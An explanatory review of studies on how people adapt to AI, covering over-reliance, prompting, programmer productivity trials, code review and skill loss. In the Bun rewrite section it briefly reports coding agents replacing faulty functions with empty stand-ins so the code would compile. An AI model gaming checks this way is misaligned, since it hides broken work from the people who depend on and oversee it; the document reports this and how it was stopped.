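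The results could also have other explanations. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed from the start. Of the 162 pupils who began, 27 who attended the workshop missed the test and another 19 did not finish the problems, which left 76 pupils from the workshop to compare with 40 others. The study doesn't show how employees would respond to similar training in work they already know well.

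People who know more about AI can still be bad at judging how well they are using it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test, using ChatGPT at least once on each. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison group from an earlier study without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. In a second study, the researchers offered 452 people money for accurate estimates and found the same pattern.

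This correlation does not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. The questionnaire asks people to rate their own abilities, so people who generally overestimate themselves could score highly on it and also expect too many correct answers. In the first study, participants filled it in after the problems, when feeling successful might have raised their ratings. Overestimating a score is also different from accepting wrong advice. Puppart and Aru mention research with the opposite pattern, in which clinicians with no familiarity with machine learning were seven times as likely as those extremely familiar with it to choose treatments that matched an AI's recommendations. That is also a correlation, and agreeing with a recommendation is not a mistake if the recommendation is right.

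### Changing the interface instead

Designers can also try to prevent over-reliance without training, by making people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of doing this, known as cognitive forcing. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Others had to wait for the recommendation or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

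More thought can also lead people to reject good advice. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who spent longer on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but the same was true of its correct recommendations. The students may have taken longer because they already had doubts, so this doesn't prove that a delay would cause either result. The finding is still a reason to count both the wrong advice people accept and the correct advice they reject when testing a forced pause.

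Adding information to the screen has had mixed results. Mozannar and colleagues' recommendations did not reliably help, even though they came from the same regions as the lessons. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference on average. In their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Moghaddam and Alipour describe research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made an answer easy to check compared with doing the task. For example, a reader can look up a line that an explanation cites from a document, but checking a plausible argument about a medical scan may take as long as reading the scan.

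A more drastic option is for the designer to decide in advance which parts of the task go to the person and which to the AI, so that people don't have to decide when to rely on it. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments of this kind for their 2024 analysis. On average, the person and AI together did better than either alone, but the result was far from statistically significant. By 2026 they had found a significant association between dividing up the work and better combined performance. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the division caused the improvement.

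No one knows whether training or a changed interface has the more lasting effect. Clerc and colleagues waited two days before testing their pupils, and most of the other experiments tested people in the same session. An interface that forces people to decide first doesn't depend on them remembering a lesson, but it works only while that step stays on the screen, and people in a hurry may learn to enter any answer to get past it. Training could carry over to other products, but people may forget it. A fair comparison would train one group, give another the changed interface, and test both again months later, with and without the forced decision.

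## Is prompting a lasting skill or a temporary workaround?

Prompting involves two abilities. One is knowing which wordings a model responds to. Many prompting guides teach phrases for getting better answers, such as "think step by step" or "you are an expert". The other is specification, which means stating what one wants, with the context and a test of success. French pupils practised part of this in Clerc and colleagues' workshop, where they learned to spot prompts that left out important information. A new model may respond differently to the same phrase, but it still won't have information about the user's situation unless someone provides it.

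Suppose a teacher has to tell parents about a change to a school trip.

| Stage | Request | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Write an email to parents about the school trip. | |
| Wording | You are an expert in school communication. Think step by step, then write an outstanding email to parents about the school trip. | New phrasing, but no new facts |
| Context | Write an email to my Year 5 parents about Thursday's museum trip. The coach now leaves at 8.00, not 8.45, and children need a packed lunch. Many of the parents are still learning English. | What has changed and who will read it |
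| Test of success | The same request, plus: Parents who read only the first two lines should know the new time. Use fewer than 100 words and don't add details I haven't given you. | A way to check the result |

The reworded request may produce a more polished email, but the model still lacks the departure time, so it has to leave a gap, ask for the time or make one up. The final version also gives the teacher something to check the draft against. The two abilities overlap in practice. Pasting in last year's email as an example shows the model what she wants, but she also has to know that models respond well to examples.

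### What beginners got wrong

Early studies found that non-experts had trouble with both abilities. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, gave people without AI expertise a prototype tool for designing a chatbot through prompts. Participants tried changes as they thought of them instead of testing them systematically, and drew general conclusions from too few results. They also expected the model to take instructions as a person would.

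In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people asked an assistant for help with unfamiliar software. One thought it worked like a search engine. Only two broke their task into steps and got the output they wanted. Participants called the prompting guidelines "not necessary" because they found it faster to keep rewording their own requests. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so they are better evidence of what prompting used to require than of what it requires now.

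### How much of an upgrade comes from the users

Users may get better results from a better model because the model itself has improved, or because they also change how they prompt it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, separated these two effects. They showed each participant one of 15 target images and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible by writing prompts for an image model. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top fifth. The model kept no memory of earlier attempts, so each prompt had to work on its own.

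The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt. Participants didn't know which they had. The analysis covered 1,893 people. For every prompt, the researchers generated ten images, used CLIP to score how similar each was to the target, and averaged the scores.

People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations, and wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer. Nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of the words in both groups' prompts, which suggests that the extra words described more of the picture.

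To find out how much the prompts had contributed, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts again on both models. If *Q*(model, prompts) is the average similarity to the target, then

total gain = *Q*(DALL-E 3, new prompts) − *Q*(DALL-E 2, old prompts)

model effect = *Q*(DALL-E 3, old prompts) − *Q*(DALL-E 2, old prompts)

prompting effect = *Q*(DALL-E 3, new prompts) − *Q*(DALL-E 3, old prompts).

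Switching from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 accounted for about half of the gain (0.0084), and the change in people's prompts accounted for about the other half (0.0079). The more detailed prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 3 gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only when the model could use it.

The even split is less certain than it looks, because the prompting effect was only moderately significant (p = 0.024). The study also compared separate groups, and no participant switched models. It therefore shows that people who practise on a stronger model write prompts that suit it, but not how readily someone with months of DALL-E 2 habits would change them. Nor did the study test which changes to the prompts helped. The longer descriptions suggest that specifying more detail helped, but some of the gain may have come from learning which phrases DALL-E 3 handled well.

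Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts removed 58 per cent of the gain from DALL-E 3 (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 76 per cent). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or changed the meaning. It had received the prompt but not the target image, so it could only guess at what was missing. Someone who wants any attractive picture of a kitchen might welcome those guesses, but a participant trying to copy a particular kitchen would not.

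Jahani and colleagues also argue, using a simple mathematical model, that people put more effort into prompts when the AI is more capable. They write the quality of the output as 1 − *e*^(−*θsx*), where *θ* is the AI's capability, *s* the user's skill and *x* the user's effort. If each unit of effort costs *k*, the best amount of effort is

*x*\* = ln(*θs*/*k*) / (*θs*).

The best amount of effort increases with capability only while *θs* is less than *e* (about 2.7) times *k*. Take a user with *s* = 1 and an upgrade from *θ* = 0.5 to *θ* = 1. If effort is very burdensome, with *k* = 0.4, the best amount rises from 0.45 to 0.92. If it is less burdensome, with *k* = 0.1, the best amount falls from 3.2 to 2.3, because the better AI needs less help to produce a good result. So under this formula, some users could write less as models improve, even though the participants in this experiment wrote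 more.

### What software can take over

Prompt optimisation automates the search for a good prompt. Suppose a company wants a model to sort customers' emails into complaints and questions, and staff have already labelled several hundred of them correctly. A typical algorithm then works like this:

1. Run the current prompt on a batch of labelled emails and collect the mistakes. Here, the model has labelled "Why hasn't my parcel arrived?" as a question.
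2. Give a language model the prompt and the mistakes, and ask what is wrong with the prompt. It might answer that the prompt doesn't cover questions that report a problem.
3. Ask for several new versions that fix this. One might be: "Label an email as a complaint if it reports a problem, even if the customer asks a question."
4. Score every version on other labelled emails and keep the best few.
5. Repeat until the scores stop improving, then check the winner on emails that the algorithm hasn't used.

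The company's staff no longer have to find the right wording, but someone still has to decide that the parcel email is a complaint, and those labels now specify much of the task. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, includes a case study in which automated search was promising but worked best when the process included human revision.

An optimiser needs many similar cases with known answers, which the teacher with one email to write doesn't have. A chatbot could instead ask her when the coach leaves. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete requests into pieces to test how well models handle information that people provide gradually. One request was a maths problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user began with only "How long before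 Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then revealed at most one fact per turn.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90 per cent with the full request to 65 per cent with the split one. The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 39 per cent, which doesn't match these two figures. The models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, answer too early and then rely on their wrong answers. Another language model played the user, so these were not natural conversations. Laban and colleagues think models may do worse in real ones, because the simulated user stayed on topic and had all the necessary information.

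One explanation is that developers usually train models to give the best immediate reply, and a question looks less helpful than an answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model on how the whole conversation turned out instead. For each possible reply, a second model with a hidden goal plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of these simulated conversations:

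score = success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interactivity.

Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. A question about tone adds nothing to the article directly, but it can earn a high reward if it leads to a better article later. Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with the original small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they tested both with and without an instruction to ask clarifying questions.

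| Task | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: similarity to the intended article (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The reported average improvement of 18.5 per cent over the instructed model is relative, and the actual gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. The instruction alone had helped somewhat, but it also made the model ask unnecessary questions. In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, and CollabLLM increased their satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent. These results are better evidence of its value to users than conversations between two models.

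### Whether prompting tricks still work

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that general-purpose prompting tricks now make little difference to many tasks, especially with models that reason before they answer. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Without built-in reasoning, models were 3.9 to 4.7 percentage points more accurate with five techniques that made them work through a problem than when asked for the answer straight away. The differences between the five were not significant. With reasoning switched on, no technique improved accuracy by more than about half a point.

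By contrast, turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1. The phrase "think step by step" once prompted models to work through problems in steps, which many now do without it. However, Preet and colleagues tried the full set of techniques only on openly available reasoning models, and gave those hosted by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic just the basic prompt.

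Politeness doesn't seem to be a reliable trick either. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and its smaller version 198 difficult science questions, repeating each question 100 times per wording. GPT-4o's share of correct answers sometimes differed greatly between "please answer" and "I order you to answer", by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These differences nearly cancelled out over all the questions, so a user could not know in advance which wording would help.

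Telling the model how to format its answer had a clearer effect. With this instruction, the share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly on all 100 attempts rose by 8.6 percentage points. But when a question counted as correct if most attempts were right, the difference was 1.5 points and could easily have been chance. The instruction made the model more consistent without clearly changing how many questions it usually got right.

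In programming, how much structured prompts help depends on the model. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested older and newer versions of three model families by having them write 218 Python functions. Structured prompts, such as those with examples or instructions to reason, helped GPT-4o less than they had helped GPT-3.5, and sometimes made its code worse. The newer Qwen model still benefited substantially from examples. The study covers one past change of generation, so it can't show whether today's models still need examples.

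Researchers also disagree about how sensitive models are to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) treats this sensitivity as an unsolved problem and cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the problem to scoring. In tests of seven models with 12 prompt templates, rigid scoring methods often rejected correct answers because of how the model had phrased them. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, performance varied much less between prompts. But a company whose software accepts only one exact format still has to deal with variation in phrasing, even when the answers are correct.

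### What models can't guess

People who expect prompting to disappear can point to the fading value of set phrases and to how much models now get right without instructions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (*What Prompts Don't Say*, 2025) tested 60 requirements a developer might have for software that explains code, gives travel advice or writes product descriptions. They left some requirements out of each prompt and checked whether the models met them anyway. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98 per cent of the time. For requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, the figure was 65.2 per cent, so some of those instructions may be unnecessary. The reasoning model o3-mini did better than the older Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests users will be able to leave more out as models improve.

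The same experiment also supports the view that people will still need to specify what they want. Models met unstated formatting requirements in 70.7 per cent of cases, but they met unstated requirements that applied only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather, in only 22.9 per cent. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average. Large drops in that rate after a model update were nearly twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. These results matter most to developers, whose prompts have to work for many customers, and less to the teacher, who can read her one email and correct it.

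Stating every requirement is not enough either. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, models followed them less accurately, by up to 19 per cent. Standard prompt optimisers helped little, so the researchers built two that checked each requirement separately, which improved performance by 4.8 per cent on average. One of them also selected which requirements to state and which to leave to the model, and shortened prompts by 43 per cent. Software can therefore help decide what to include in a prompt, once someone has listed the requirements and provided a way to check them.

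*Context Engineering* (2026), a position paper about AI in companies, calls prompting a baseline skill and rejects the claim that it is dead. The results from reasoning models count against that view if prompting means knowing special phrases. Jahani and colleagues' experiment offers the view some support if prompting means specifying what you want, since participants did better with detailed prompts and worse when GPT-4 guessed at their intentions. But those participants could see the target image throughout. Most people have no such picture and may find out what they want only when they see a draft that gets it wrong.

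People may then specify what they want less by writing a complete prompt and more by answering questions and judging drafts, as programmers who instruct coding agents already do. Software with access to the teacher's calendar could look up the new departure time, but the calendar would not show whether she prefers a short email that every parent can read or a longer one that answers their likely questions.

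## How have programmers changed their work around AI assistants?

Programmers were among the first workers to use language models every day, and the tools have changed so fast that many have had to relearn how to work with them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes three generations of these tools. Autocomplete, which spread after GitHub Copilot launched in June 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. A synchronous agent writes and edits code while the programmer directs it in conversation. An asynchronous agent takes a whole task and works alone until the task is finished.

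Suppose an online shop prints the wrong date on invoices for Australian customers. With autocomplete, the programmer finds the faulty line, starts typing a new one and accepts or ignores the suggested ending. With a synchronous agent, she describes the fault, watches the agent search the files, and stops it if it starts editing the wrong file. With an asynchronous agent, she writes a description of the fault, works on something else and comes back to a finished change. With each successive tool, she writes less code and has to check more code that she didn't write.

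*Grounded Copilot* (Barke et al., 2022), a study of AI assistants at the autocomplete stage, found that programmers used Copilot in two ways. In acceleration, they knew what to write and used the tool to write it faster. In exploration, they were unsure how to proceed and looked through its suggestions for ideas. Short suggestions suit acceleration because they don't break the programmer's flow, while exploration calls for several alternatives to compare and test. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) modelled how programmers behaved with such tools and how much time and effort using them took.

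Later studies use a few terms for how programmers share code. A repository stores a project's code. Programmers record a set of edits as a commit and submit finished work as a pull request, which colleagues can review before merging it into the project. A release is a version packaged for users.

The share of code that AI now writes varies widely. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues) estimates from code on GitHub that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the US. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that, by April 2026, labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

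### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial to find out whether AI tools saved experienced programmers time (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

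The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing reported bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether to allow AI. They finalized the list first so that nobody could appear more productive by splitting a job into smaller ones. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes that reviewers requested.

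The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The table applies the average results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times (1 would be perfect). But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and months of using it on their own projects hardly changed their minds. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

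Screen recordings of 74 tasks showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. Only 44 per cent had used Cursor before, but there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The study examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown with data from only 16 people, so these explanations are tentative.

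The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reproduced this result from METR's data, but a different method for small samples gave an interval that just included zero. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against the 20 per cent time saving that developers believed they had made than for a 19 per cent slowdown.

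### Why the follow-up is hard to read

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new developers 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The measured reduction was smaller for the new developers even though their projects included smaller and newer ones, where Becker and colleagues had thought AI might help more.

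METR's results went from a 19 per cent slowdown to an 18 per cent saving, but better tools may not explain the whole change. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, though it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

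Holding back tasks distorts the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, eight take 9.5 hours each and two take only 2 hours each, so her total falls from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20 per cent. If she keeps those two tasks out of the study, METR sees a fall from 80 hours to 76, a saving of 5 per cent.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, calculated a saving of about 20 per cent using values deliberately chosen to favour large effects. This figure shows how much selection could matter and is not a best guess.

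Timing the work had also become harder. Developers often did something unrelated while an agent worked, so they weren't sure how many hours to report. Some chose different kinds of task now that they had agents, and one never completed any of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. These reactions show that programmers had changed their expectations and habits, but they don't show that programmers were right about how much time AI saved. The developers in the first trial had also been confident that AI made them faster.

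### Feeling faster, writing more and releasing more

Programmers' productivity can mean how much faster they feel, how much code they produce, or how much finished software reaches users. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One reason for the gap is that AI makes some unimportant jobs quick enough to be worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a researcher could have read in a table.

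Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

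Most productivity studies count activity. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of programmers' productivity, which commonly relied on activity measures. A study by He and colleagues used an unusually long record of activity, covering 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers could use commercial AI tools without a spending limit.

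The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this, so researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, while allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their preferred estimate was that AI use at its April 2026 level raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods estimated average increases since adoption of 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level.

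Output rose by about 12 per cent when developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Practice may have helped, but the models also improved during the same months, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, compared with 12 per cent in older ones, which was not statistically significant. This pattern is consistent with the slowdown that METR measured in mature projects.

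The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a public target gives developers a reason to split their work into more requests. Developers also produced more features and bug fixes, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. These results suggest that developers did more work, but they don't measure how useful it was.

Demirer and colleagues studied later stages of the work, closer to finished software. They combined public data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with Microsoft's records of AI use. They then matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools.

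| What the researchers counted | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

To explain why the gains shrink, the researchers use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. With equal weights, which are only for illustration, one stage looks like this:

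*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *X* is the code that arrives, *H* is the human effort of reviewing and releasing it, and *Y* is what comes out. The exponent −3 corresponds to the researchers' estimate of how poorly more code substitutes for human effort (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). Suppose *X* and *H* both start at 1. If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. Even with unlimited code, it could never rise by more than 26 per cent.

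New app releases increased in three of the four marketplaces the study examined, though only mildly in one of the three. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where AI could have helped.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

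An agent can write several changes in the time it takes a person to understand one. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
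| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Code review became slower and less thorough. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. AI-authored pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than other requests of similar size by the same author.

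It is not clear how much quality suffered. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss faults that take months to appear. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes less reassuring data that the software-analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. In that data, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

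*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Among people working with AI, contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster and with less scrutiny than even core members. When people do review AI-written code, it may take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no such increase at their company.

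Approving a change quickly can be an appropriate way to rely on AI if the change is correct and easy to check. But reviewing code also teaches programmers how their colleagues' parts of a system work, which they don't learn when the review is automated. They might also lose the skill to check code themselves, but that is a separate question.

### New ways of working with agents

Some programmers now put more work into instructions and checks before an agent starts. They may write a file of standing instructions for every agent on a project, or use automated tests to define what the finished program must do. Many developers also now run several agents at once, according to METR (2026). There is less evidence on the other practices. *On Autopilot?* found that guidelines for agents remained scarce in open-source projects.

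The programmer Jarred Sumner used all of these practices to translate Bun, a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says he wanted to prevent recurring memory faults, many of which Rust can catch before a program runs. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. The work went roughly as follows:

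1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the AI model Claude how to translate patterns from Zig into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents added a second file on how long each piece of data should stay in memory.
2. He tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections.
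3. He ran the process on the remaining files, with about 64 agents working at once at the peak.
4. Agents worked through roughly 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling, and then through failed tests. Bun's tests, which make more than a million individual checks, were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version.

The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Much of Sumner's own work was adjusting this process. At first, agents sharing a folder disrupted one another's unfinished work, so he banned the commands that caused this. When he asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced some faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

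After 11 days every test passed and Sumner merged the new version. He had read much of the code beside the original, but the change added more than a million lines, so part of his review was checking whether the AI reviewers were catching mistakes. Giving each agent a small unit, such as one file, made the job manageable for the agents, but Sumner still had an enormous pull request to review. Pull requests also grew at He and colleagues' company, so there is little sign that programmers there were keeping changes small to make them easier to review.

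The tests did not catch every fault. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. In one case, a line of code that looked nearly identical in both languages ran in every Zig version but was missing from the released Rust version, which broke a feature that updates web pages during development. He also says the new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Willison (2026), who writes about software, found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already using the new version there.

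That check doesn't show how much time the project saved. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but no team tried it. He created Bun and had translated similar code by hand before. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and he used a model that was not yet public. At public prices, the AI use before the merge would have cost about $165,000. Most programmers who ask an agent for a new feature have no earlier version to compare it with and must decide what the tests should check.

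## What skills do people gain or lose as they adapt?

A programmer who lets AI both write and review code may eventually be unable to check it herself. Researchers call it deskilling when someone loses a skill through lack of practice. A newcomer who has always used agents may never have learned to check code. But working with a stronger system can also make people better at doing the work on their own.

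Whether people gain or lose skills depends on practice, feedback and effort. People learn a skill by trying something, finding out that it is wrong and working out why. If an AI supplies the finished answer, the learner can skip those steps and may never acquire the skill. People who already have the skill keep it by using it, so it can fade if the AI does the work or if they start to wait for its prompts. People can improve if they compare a stronger system's choices with their own and then go on making choices without it.

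### Skills that people never acquire

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the programmers as mostly junior, though more than half had coded for at least seven years. They had 35 minutes to write two short programs using instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

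The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper gives the gap as 17 per cent. They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. But all of them finished both programs, while 4 of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median programmer hit three errors without AI and one with it. Some errors were typos, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio runs functions, which the quiz tested. The two groups' scores differed most on questions about finding errors in code.

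The researchers also watched recordings of the screens and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
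| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who asked the AI for explanations tended to learn more, even if they let it write the code. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so extra work doesn't help unless it involves thinking about the code. But the groups were tiny, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such experiments, points out that people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more capable. The researchers also told participants to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which gave them less reason to learn Trio than a real job would.

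*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two chatbots in an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others used either GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor. Both ran on GPT-4, but GPT Tutor's prompt included the correct solution, common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the full answer.

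The table adds each chatbot's estimated effect to the average score of the classes without AI.

| | Practice score, % | Exam score, % |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. Pupils most often just asked it for the answer, which suggests that they learned less because they had skipped the work. GPT Base was also often wrong, giving the correct answer only 51 per cent of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked for it directly. If wrong solutions had misled the pupils, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones GPT Base got wrong, but the researchers found no clear sign of this for errors in reasoning.

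GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but the pupils who used it learned no more than those with only books, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. GPT Tutor had both hints and teachers' notes, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. Pupils with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

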